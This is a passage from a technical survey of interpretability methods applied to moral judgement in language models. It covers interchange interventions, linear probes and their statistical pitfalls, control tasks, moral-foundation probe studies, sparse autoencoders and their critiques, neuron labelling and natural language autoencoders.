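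Disabling part of each program doesn't distinguish them in this case. If we freeze the consent variable at "yes", the first program's verdict on the punch without consent changes to excused, and its other three verdicts stay the same. Overwriting one entry in the second program's table has the same effect. Freezing either variable at either value changes exactly one verdict, so overwriting a single entry can always produce the same result.

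Copying a state from one run into another works better. We run the program on one case, save the state that carries the information about consent, and insert it while the program runs on a different case. In the first program that state is the consent variable, but in the second it has to be the case number, because nothing else before the verdict depends on consent.

| Case being judged | Consent state copied from | Two-variable program | Lookup program |
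|---|---|---|---|
| Punch, with consent | Tap, without consent | Wrong | Permissible |
| Tap, with consent | Punch, without consent | Permissible | Wrong |

In the first row, both original cases are permissible, so a program can output "wrong" only by combining the harm from one case with the missing consent from the other. The two-variable program does this, while the lookup program repeats the verdict of the case that supplied the number.

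A larger set of cases would make freezing informative too. With ten harmful acts instead of one, freezing consent at "yes" would excuse all ten in the two-variable program, but we would have to overwrite ten entries in the lookup program to get the same result. This is Evans's pattern of loss applied to moral judgments. To run a version of Davies's test, we could use stories about punches to teach the program that consent given under threat doesn't count. If the program has a single consent variable, its verdicts on tattoos agreed to under threat should change as well.

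The result also depends on how the lookup program writes its case number. If it uses two binary digits, one for harm and one for consent, we can copy the consent digit alone and the program will behave like the rival program. That seems right, because this version contains both variables and uses the table only to combine them. The example is also easier than real research because we know where each variable is. In a network, researchers have to find the variables, and some philosophers argue that with enough freedom in choosing where they are, any system implements any computation.

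### Moral grammar

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, makes a claim of this kind about people in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). He argues that people have a moral grammar, a set of tacit rules they apply to actions much as speakers apply grammar to sentences. On his account, the mind first converts a story into a structured description of the act, which separates the agent's goal and means from the side effects. It then applies rules like those of criminal law. These include prohibitions on battery and homicide, and the principle of double effect, which can permit harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good but not as the means.

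People are more willing to divert a trolley than to push someone to their death, which fits the rules. Diverting the trolley from five people towards one kills that person as a side effect, whereas pushing a man off a footbridge into its path uses him as the means of stopping it. Another pair of stories sends the trolley onto a loop that leads back to the five. In one story a man on the loop stops the trolley, and in the other a heavy object behind the man stops it. More people accept diverting the trolley in the second story, though the two are nearly identical in wording and outcome.

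Mikhail's inference from this fit to rules in the mind has some support. People can judge stories that are new to them, and often cannot say what principle separates the ones they accept from the ones they reject. Their judgements about new stories are evidence against the idea that they rely on a stored list of cases, just as understanding a new sentence would be evidence against 100 separate states. But these judgements don't favour double effect over other rules that would sort most of the stories the same way.

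Some evidence points to such a rival. Joshua Greene and colleagues reported in 2009 that people are more willing to throw a switch that drops the man onto the track through a trapdoor than to push him. His body is the means of stopping the trolley in both cases, so double effect alone predicts no difference. Mikhail could add a rule about physical force, but then the good fit of the original rules would be weaker evidence that the mind contains them.

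In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion. These people were unusually willing to approve of emotionally aversive harms that would save more people, but their judgements of less emotional dilemmas were normal. The simplest reading is that emotion contributes to judgements about emotionally aversive harms, although the damage might instead affect a stage that comes after Mikhail's rules.

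Language models make the inference from fitting a rule to computing it look even weaker. Two GPT-3.5 models reproduced the human pattern in the trolley cases, perhaps by imitation. If a good fit were enough to show that people compute double effect, it would also show that these models do. Mikhail's account is more useful as a hypothesis about which variables to look for, such as whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Researchers could then try to copy that variable from one story into another, as with consent. This is far easier to do in a language model than in a brain.

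### When a fitting description is enough

For some purposes, a rule that fits the outputs is enough. A hospital choosing a model to advise on treatment may want to know whether the advice changes with the patient's name. If it does, patients are worse off whatever computation is responsible, and well-designed matched prompts can reveal the problem.

A description of the outputs can also cover more systems than a description of the algorithm. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* defends theories that specify what a class of algorithms has in common and leave out how each one works. An omission bias that appears in eight models is a single finding about their outputs, though each model may produce it differently. A mechanism found in one of them might apply only to that model.

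Mechanistic work also depends on such descriptions. Devitt argues that nobody could have begun to explain how a bee produces its dance without first knowing what the dance indicates. Slezak quotes Chomsky's 1965 remark that the dispute over whether linguists should study the mind "has to do only with goals and interests".

The difference between the two programs from the consent example matters when someone wants to alter the model. Suppose both programs are extended to cover ten harmful acts, and a developer finds that both wrongly accept consent given under threat. Correcting how the two-variable program detects consent fixes its verdicts on all ten acts, but the lookup program needs a separate correction to the entry for each act. Before making a correction, the developer could not have told from the verdicts which program they had.

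## Information that can be read from activations

The developer could not tell from the verdicts alone whether the model keeps track of consent, but might be able to tell from the activations. Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "consent" or "no consent", from the activation at one layer. Training the probe does not change the language model.

### Training a linear probe

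A linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights as long as $h$, and $b$ is a single number. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $p$ can serve as the probability that the story has the label.

In the earlier example with a two-entry residual stream, activations averaged (4, 5) for sympathetic prompts and (1, 1) for condemning ones. Suppose a probe for sympathetic framing has $w$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $b$ = −3.9. For the average sympathetic activation, $w \cdot h + b$ is 2.4 + 4.0 − 3.9 = 2.5, which gives a 92% probability of sympathetic framing. For the average condemning activation, the result is −2.5, which gives 8%.

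To find the probe's weights, a researcher runs the model on labelled stories and saves one activation for each, usually the one at the last token or the average over all tokens. The probe starts with arbitrary weights, and a training algorithm adjusts them in small steps to raise the probability it assigns to the correct labels. The researcher then tests the probe on stories not used in training.

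The difference of means, which gave the earlier framing direction of (3, 4), is a simpler method that needs no training. Here it gives the same direction as the probe's weights. With real activations, the two methods usually give somewhat different directions. A probe can learn to give less weight to entries that vary a lot within each group, while the difference of means depends only on the group averages.

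High accuracy on held-out stories justifies the claim that the layer encodes the label for text like the test stories. It does not show that the model uses the label. For example, Konrad and colleagues could decode moral framing from a base model's activations even though the framing did not affect the model's judgements.

### Sixty-four points in 2,048 dimensions

Accuracy on the training stories shows almost nothing. If we mark three points on a sheet of paper, not all on one line, and colour each one red or blue, a straight line can always separate the colours. With four points this can fail, as when two opposite corners of a square are red and the other two are blue. Each extra dimension allows one more point, so in 2,048 dimensions a flat boundary can separate up to 2,049 points in general position, however we colour them.

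Suppose a researcher has 64 training sentences and activations with 2,048 entries. Let $H$ be the matrix with one activation in each row, and let $y$ be a list of 64 labels, each +1 or −1, in any order at all. A perfect probe only needs weights that satisfy $Hw = y$, which is 64 equations with 2,048 unknowns. As long as no activation is a weighted sum of the others, one solution is

$$w = H^{\top}(HH^{\top})^{-1}y$$

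because multiplying it by $H$ gives back $y$. The formula works for all $2^{64}$ possible labellings, including any that we get by flipping coins. A probe can therefore reach 100% training accuracy even if the activations contain nothing about morality.

A probe trained on labels assigned by coin flip would score about 50% on new sentences, so held-out accuracy is informative. But it is imprecise when the test set is small. A perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. A researcher who reports the best of many layers will also tend to pick one that scored well partly by chance.

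### Word cues and control tasks

A probe may also do well on new stories just by detecting words like "desperate", if most of the sympathetic stories contain them.

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on the five parts of ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios about duty, consequences, virtue, justice and common sense. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on one part often failed on another. Accuracy was 67% from duty to virtue and 51% from common sense to justice. They took this as evidence that the model represents ethical frameworks separately. After submitting the paper, however, they reworded the test scenarios and found that the probes' predictions for the original and reworded versions were only weakly correlated. Each part of ETHICS also has its own format, so a probe that had learned one format would fail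 on the others even if the model made no distinction between frameworks.

A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with ELMo, an early language model, and the task of labelling each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. They made a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, so "cat" might always have tag 17. Grammatical information doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

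| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but it could memorise nearly any tagging, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

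Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, which makes the control an artificial memorisation exercise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe scored 74% on the control task and so looked the least selective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A probe needs only the identity of each word to do the control task, and assigning random tags doesn't remove that information from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that is complicated or needs many examples then scores worse, even if it ends up accurate.

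Researchers also train the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the probe does equally well there, the model's training did not create the information.

Selectivity is still in use, and the November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context. Some recent studies design the control around the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of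 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For moral stories, the most likely shortcut is vocabulary, so a good study would include a classifier that uses only the words and test the probe on stories with new wording.

### Six moral directions

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe for each of six moral foundations, including liberty, at every layer of two base models. OLMo-2 1B is an ordinary transformer. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of 64 alternative feed-forward blocks in every layer. For each foundation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, syntax and topic. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs and tested on the other 8. The activations have 2,048 entries, so each probe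 had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training points, as in the situation described above.

Every probe reached 100% test accuracy in at least one layer. In OLMo-2 1B, average accuracy rose from 51% before training to 73% after 1,000 training steps and 97% after 5,000, so training created the information. Vocabulary alone might still explain the result, because the probes scored at least 94% after the first layer, when the model has had little opportunity to combine words into larger meanings. The low accuracy before training doesn't rule this out, because an untrained network doesn't represent "cruel" and "vicious" as similar, so training a probe on one of these words wouldn't help it classify the other.

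Each probe was trained only to separate moral sentences from neutral ones, not to distinguish care from fairness. The evidence that the model distinguishes the foundations comes from the angles between the six sets of probe weights. The cosines of these angles would be close to 1 if the model had a single detector for moral content, and close to 0 if the foundations had nothing in common. The mean cosine was 0.26 in a middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, and similar in OLMoE and OLMo-2 7B. Probes built in the same way for six non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) had a mean cosine of 0.013.

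These directions are fairly stable. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs and retrained the probes, the new directions typically had a cosine above 0.8 with the originals from the seventh layer onwards. But the cosines depend on the method. In the first layer, the mean was 0.22 for probe weights and 0.41 for differences of means. The choice of neutral sentences affects them even more. When the non-moral probes shared one pool of neutral sentences instead of using a matched sentence for each example, their mean cosine was 0.53, higher than the moral figure. Cosines from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both chose their neutral text in the same way.

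The six moral directions seem to share something, but it may be emotional charge rather than morality, since moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study did not test this explanation. The non-moral concepts are a weak comparison because only sentiment is closely tied to emotion, and there is no reason to expect tense and formality to have much in common. Six kinds of emotional but non-moral content would be a fairer comparison.

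Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the directions form the individualizing and binding groups that Moral Foundations Theory predicts, with liberty in the individualizing group. The test compared the cosines within and between the groups, then repeated the calculation for every way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten such divisions, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10, and the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. For OLMo-2 1B, the p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, and the predicted division never ranked above fourth. The study therefore found no evidence for the division, but it could easily have missed a small effect. By contrast, Yu and colleagues report that the arrangement of the foundations in the models they studied matches human judgements.

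Reblitz-Richardson highlights a different grouping, care with sanctity, which appeared in 10 of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B when an algorithm clustered the directions. This grouping also looks weak, because care is closer to another foundation than to sanctity in all three layers for which the paper gives the full set of cosines.

Another experiment added random noise to the activations until the probes failed. Probes on OLMoE tolerated less than half as much noise as those on OLMo-2 1B, but OLMoE's activations are also smaller, and scaling the noise to the size of the activations removed most of the gap. The encoding was therefore probably about equally robust in both models.

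### Tension in moral dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson makes a stronger claim about dilemmas: "The model represents moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment." The evidence comes from 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, care conflicts with authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair of foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences, using 16 dilemmas and their matches for training and the other 4 for testing.

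The study then measured how much of each dilemma direction lies in the plane spanned by its two foundation directions. This share is 1 for a direction in the plane and 0 for one at right angles to it. The average share was 0.12 at the best layer, compared with 0.04 for planes spanned by foundations not involved in the dilemma. The two foundations contributed about equally. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the remaining 88% to features of the conflict, such as tension and trade-offs.

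An overlap of 0.12 is small. If three foundation directions all have a cosine of 0.26 with one another, the share of one that lies in the plane of the other two is 2 × 0.26² / 1.26, or about 0.11. The direction for a dilemma about care and authority therefore overlaps with those two foundations about as much as the loyalty direction does. Dilemmas that share a foundation do have more similar directions than those that don't (a mean cosine of 0.27 against 0.20), which suggests that the directions carry some information about which concerns a story raises.

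The other 88% may represent something other than tension. The probes could be detecting any difference between a dramatic story and a neutral sentence, and Reblitz-Richardson's analysis suggests that the dilemma directions cluster apart from the foundation directions because of differences in style. Estimation error also contributes to the 88%, because 16 pairs are too few to estimate a direction precisely in 2,048 dimensions. A better test would compare the nurse's dilemma with a similar story in which protocol allows the painkiller, so that care and authority agree.

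The equal contributions don't show that the judgement is unresolved either. A story about suffering and rules could activate both directions whatever the model concludes. Each dilemma direction also summarises 16 stories, so it could look balanced even if the model resolved half of them in favour of care and the rest in favour of authority. The models were not asked for verdicts, so we can't tell whether they had reached any.

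### Rules and consequences

A probe for one property can succeed by detecting a correlated property. If most questions about rules in a dataset have the answer "unacceptable" and most questions about consequences have the answer "acceptable", a probe for the type of question could work by detecting the answer. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) removes this confound with a two-by-two design. Half of the questions appeal to a rule ("Given the social rule that...") and half to outcomes ("Considering the outcomes..."), and each half contains equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable acts, so the answer does not predict the type of question.

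Shi trained one probe for framing and one for the verdict in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In Qwen, the framing direction had a correlation of 0.90 with framing and 0.03 with the verdict, while the verdict direction had a correlation of 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with framing. The other two models gave similar results. Shi concludes that the models do not place framing and verdict on a single scale of strictness.

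These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because Shi computed them on the 720 examples used to train the probes. Qwen's activations have 3,584 entries, so probes could have produced much the same pattern for any two balanced sets of labels, even random ones. Both probes also scored 100% on 240 held-out questions, which is better evidence. The verdict probe's score is still hard to interpret, because Qwen's own answers to those questions were right only 61% of the time. Either the model fails to use information in its activations, or the correct labels correlate with some superficial feature of the questions.

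The two-by-two design also does not control for the wording of the questions. Classifiers using only word counts could identify the framing of every held-out question. Shi therefore wrote 32 new items with different phrasing, on which the activation probe scored 59%, the word-count classifiers 50% and 44%, and a hand-written list of keywords 75%. With 32 items, the 95% interval for the activation probe runs from about 42% to 75%, so its accuracy may be no better than chance. In another test, Shi left one source of questions out of training at a time. The probe was at least 90% accurate on three of the four sources, but only 52% accurate on the one where both kinds of question begin with "Given that". A question's source also partly predicted its framing, because Shi balanced the design overall but not within each source.

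Shi also tried changing the activations. Adding the framing direction moved Qwen's logit gap about 2.3 times as far as adding random directions, though Shi tested only two random directions. The paper is inconsistent about the sign of the effect. For rule-framed questions about acceptable acts, one table gives a shift of +2.0 and another gives −1.1 for what appears to be the same experiment. Removing the directions had almost no selective effect. For neutrally framed prompts, the model's position along the framing direction did not predict which style of reasoning it chose. Shi claims only that the models are sensitive to the style of a question, and leaves open whether they reason in the corresponding way.

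### Separable categories and similar activations

Probes can succeed even when the difference between two groups is a very small part of the activations. Li, Teng and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, set a harder standard and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They started from prototype theory in psychology, which holds that people categorise things by their resemblance to a typical case. They built 251,000 moral vectors from a collection of everyday social norms, which was also one of Shi's sources, and compared them with the internal representations of 23 models. The models failed to represent the distinction between opposed moral categories, or how typical an act is of its category. Larger models and models with alignment training were no better. Li and colleagues call this moral indifference.

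This can be true even if probes work perfectly. Suppose an activation has 100 entries, where 99 depend on the topic and one depends on whether an act is kind or cruel. A probe could read that one entry and never make a mistake. Yet comforting a crying child and mocking one would have nearly identical activations, while two kind acts in different settings might have very different ones. Reblitz-Richardson found something similar in the larger OLMo-2. When an algorithm grouped moral sentences by their activations alone, the groups hardly matched the foundations, scoring 0.03 where 1 is a perfect match.

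"Indifference" therefore seems too strong a word. A small difference in the activations can still determine the verdict if later layers amplify it, and similarity between activations doesn't measure this amplification. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, September 2026) more cautiously describes moral categories as "weakly preserved" in 23 models.

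The September paper also suggests that the overall arrangement of the activations matters for robustness. Li and colleagues trained models on the same 251,334 human annotations in two ways. Training on responses taught the models the intended judgements, but left the arrangement of moral categories largely unchanged and made the models more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Training the activations to match the human categories improved explicit judgements less, but consistently made the models more robust. This second kind of training could also change other things inside a model, so the new arrangement may not be the cause of the improved robustness.

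## Finding features without choosing the concept first

A probe can find only a concept that a researcher has already thought of and labelled. If a model's verdict on the pharmacy story depended partly on whether the story sounded like an exam question, probes for tone, consent and moral foundations would all miss that influence. Researchers therefore also search for features without specifying them in advance. A feature is a unit of internal representation, usually a direction or a neuron, that responds to one describable property.

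### Neurons that respond to several things

Neurons are the natural first candidates for features, but many in early studies seemed to have several unrelated jobs. In the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

A neuron like this is called polysemantic. According to the superposition hypothesis, the best-known explanation, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas, treating superposition as one possible reason for the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe.

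A small example shows how superposition could work. Suppose a layer has only two numbers to represent theft, illness and violence. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for theft, (−0.5, 0.87) for illness and (−0.5, −0.87) for violence. If a story involves only theft, the activation's dot product with the theft direction is 1, and with each of the others it is −0.5. A later layer that ignores negative values will detect only theft. If the story involves theft and illness, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the later layer can still detect both, but more weakly. If it involves all three, the vectors cancel out and the information is lost.

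The scheme therefore works only when few features are present at once. This is plausible for text, since most sentences do not mention betrayal or the planet Jupiter. The scheme also makes the network harder to interpret, because the first of the two numbers changes with all three topics.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis is right, researchers need to recover the directions from the activations. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large set, called a dictionary:

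$$h \approx \hat h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, $f_i$ is a number that is zero when feature $i$ is absent and positive when it is present, and $b$ is a constant vector. An activation from the pharmacy story might come out as 3.1 times a "medicine" direction plus 1.8 times a "break-in" direction plus 0.9 times a "parent and child" direction, with thousands of other features at zero.

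The autoencoder computes the $f_i$ from $h$ with a matrix multiplication and a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the directions and the matrix to reduce

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, $S(f)$, grows as more features become active, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the second term, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token. Some versions instead keep the largest few $f_i$ and set the rest to zero.

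*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of these dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model whose activations have 768 entries. The largest dictionary had 98,304 features, of which about 44 were active on a typical token.

### Labels as hypotheses

The directions an autoencoder learns are unlabeled, and training does not reward it for finding directions that people can understand. To label a feature, researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a language model what those passages have in common.

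The label is a hypothesis about when the feature will be active, so it can be tested on other passages. In a test called fuzzing, a language model is given the label and some passages with tokens marked, and predicts whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The usual score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

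Several labels for the same feature can pass such a test. If every passage that activates a feature describes cruelty to children, then "cruelty", "children" and "upsetting news" will all predict well when it activates. To separate them, a researcher has to write passages for which the labels give different predictions, such as one about cruelty to an adult and one about a happy child.

A label based on the preceding text may also miss what a feature does to the output. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions, because the labelling tool used only the words before each token. In many of those passages, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". Researchers have to change a feature to find out what it does, for example by steering the model with the feature's direction.

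### Random networks and divided concepts

Feature labels can score well even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, but labels for the smallest random networks scored lower.

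The test does measure something, since scores fell close to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time it appeared. Without this noise, a random network still processes the word "steal" consistently, so a feature can respond to that word and receive an accurate label. Features in the later layers of trained models were active on a wider variety of tokens than features in random networks, which mostly responded to one or a few.

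Heap and colleagues conclude only that average label scores cannot show that sparse autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which three of the same researchers worked on, offers a measure that does distinguish trained networks from randomly initialized ones. It counts how many of the features going into a feed-forward block affect each feature coming out. These connections were always substantially sparser in trained networks, even when the researchers used ordinary sparse autoencoders.

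An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations accurately without recovering the features that produced them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew which features an autoencoder should find. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features.

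Training a dictionary to use few features at a time can make it learn the wrong ones. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can have a separate feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one. The larger dictionary reconstructs the activation just as well and scores better on sparsity, but its features no longer show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

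Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 features in a dictionary, and it split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. On a sample of 1,000 features, a language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, where chance is 20%. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

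Small dictionaries, by contrast, leave features out. When Leask and colleagues doubled the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one had no close match in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". So if a researcher finds twelve features for harm and three for fairness, the difference may reflect the size of the dictionary more than the model's moral concerns. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

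### Google DeepMind's negative results

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B, including requests with added text designed to get around its refusals. They expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to ignore accidental clues in the training data and therefore work better on unfamiliar requests.

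The opposite happened. The DeepMind team trained its classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them mainly on 3,850 examples from other datasets with new disguises. An ordinary linear probe scored about 0.999, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The best single feature did worse. Classifiers that used at least five features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of request but did not transfer to unfamiliar ones as well as the linear probe did. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on a range of probing tasks. The DeepMind team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders.

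Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment tested a different claim. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. He is right that the comparison doesn't tell us whether the features are real, but another DeepMind result gives more direct evidence. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar requests than probes trained on the original activations. The reconstructions had lost some information about harmful intent, regardless of how it should be divided into concepts.

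Marks also argued that interpretable features are most valuable when no labelled data can isolate what a researcher cares about. In one experiment, he and his colleagues stopped an occupation classifier from relying on gender without using any examples that separated gender from occupation. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks accepts that this made the task less impressive.

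Most people in this debate agree that sparse autoencoders are good for generating hypotheses. The DeepMind team noticed from its features that only the harmless training examples included questions, a difference that any classifier could have exploited. Researchers at Anthropic still use such features to investigate worrying transcripts, but even a short transcript can activate thousands of features, many of them about syntax (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

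To fix this, they average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the autoencoder. In one example, a model says that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The most active token-level features concerned digits and arithmetic, whereas the most active turn-level feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the turn-level features as a full description 77% of the time. They were less useful for picking the right turn out of ten (74% accuracy, against 95% for token-level features) because they omitted the particular words.

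### The case for reading neurons directly

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they misread their evidence. One circuit in an image model had convinced him and others that networks store features in unrelated neurons. The circuit appeared to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. When he looked again, he found that nothing in the network uses that combination. He also improved the model's architecture without changing its size or training data. Afterward, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, where almost none had been.

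He makes a similar claim about language models. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, is that about 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. According to him, many jobs that seem unrelated are offshoots of an original one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

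The percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and on how many of a neuron's weaker responses one examines. Almost any mixture could pass as a single job if one explained the extra responses as offshoots of the main one, so it helps that he has watched some neurons acquire their offshoots during training. The result would also be more convincing if the same procedure found far fewer readable neurons in a network with random weights.

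If he is right, researchers could study a model's neurons without training a second network that might distort them. They would still need to find directions in the residual stream, where the individual numbers have no special status, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out.

### Neuron labels on moral dilemmas

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied automatic neuron labels to moral judgement. The researchers gave the model 54 prompts, including 31 versions of the trolley problem. Fifteen varied how someone could divert the trolley, such as by pulling a lever or bribing a bystander, and sixteen varied who the potential victims were. The remaining prompts included other dilemmas, policy questions and role-playing scenarios. For each prompt, the interpretability platform Transluce listed tens of thousands of unusually active neurons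 with a description of each. The researchers counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a term such as "moral", "harm" or "fairness", after removing 88 neurons whose descriptions used such words in another sense.

| | Trolley prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of listed neurons with an ethics label | about 5% | about 5% |
| Share among the ten most active | about 20% | about 10% |
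| Median position of the first such neuron | 3 | 9 |

Ethics-related neurons were equally common in both groups but ranked higher for trolley problems. Changing the mechanism or the victims had no detectable effect on their rank. The descriptions of some of the most active neurons matched the setting of the story, such as its levers. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's vocabulary may determine which features dominate, and that these features then frame the model's answer.

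There are simpler explanations. The list gives each neuron's peak activity over the whole conversation, including the model's reply, and does not record which token produced the peak. A neuron labelled "ethical dilemmas" may have been responding to the words "ethical dilemma" in an answer the model had already started to write. The 5% figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison. All the prompts concerned morality or policy, and a request for a recipe might have given a similar number.

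An observational study like this can show which neurons are active on which prompts, which gives researchers candidates to investigate, but it can't show which of them affect the verdict. The most active neuron could be one for levers that has no effect on whether the model chooses to divert the trolley, while a much less active neuron could be decisive. Finding few neurons with ethics labels also isn't evidence that the model ignores ethics, because it might reach a verdict using many neurons for injury, age and consent whose descriptions don't contain the word "moral". Dasdan and colleagues accept these limits and leave the causal question to experiments that change the activations.

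The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 trolley problems, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite answer in 11. These answers came from different runs of the model than the neuron lists, so a particular verdict can't be matched to the neurons that were active when the model gave it.

### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders built at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from the description alone.

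The two copies train together. The reconstructor learns to reduce its error, and the verbalizer receives a higher reward the smaller that error is. The standard score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat h\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

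This objective doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some verbalizers began producing garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, and penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style.

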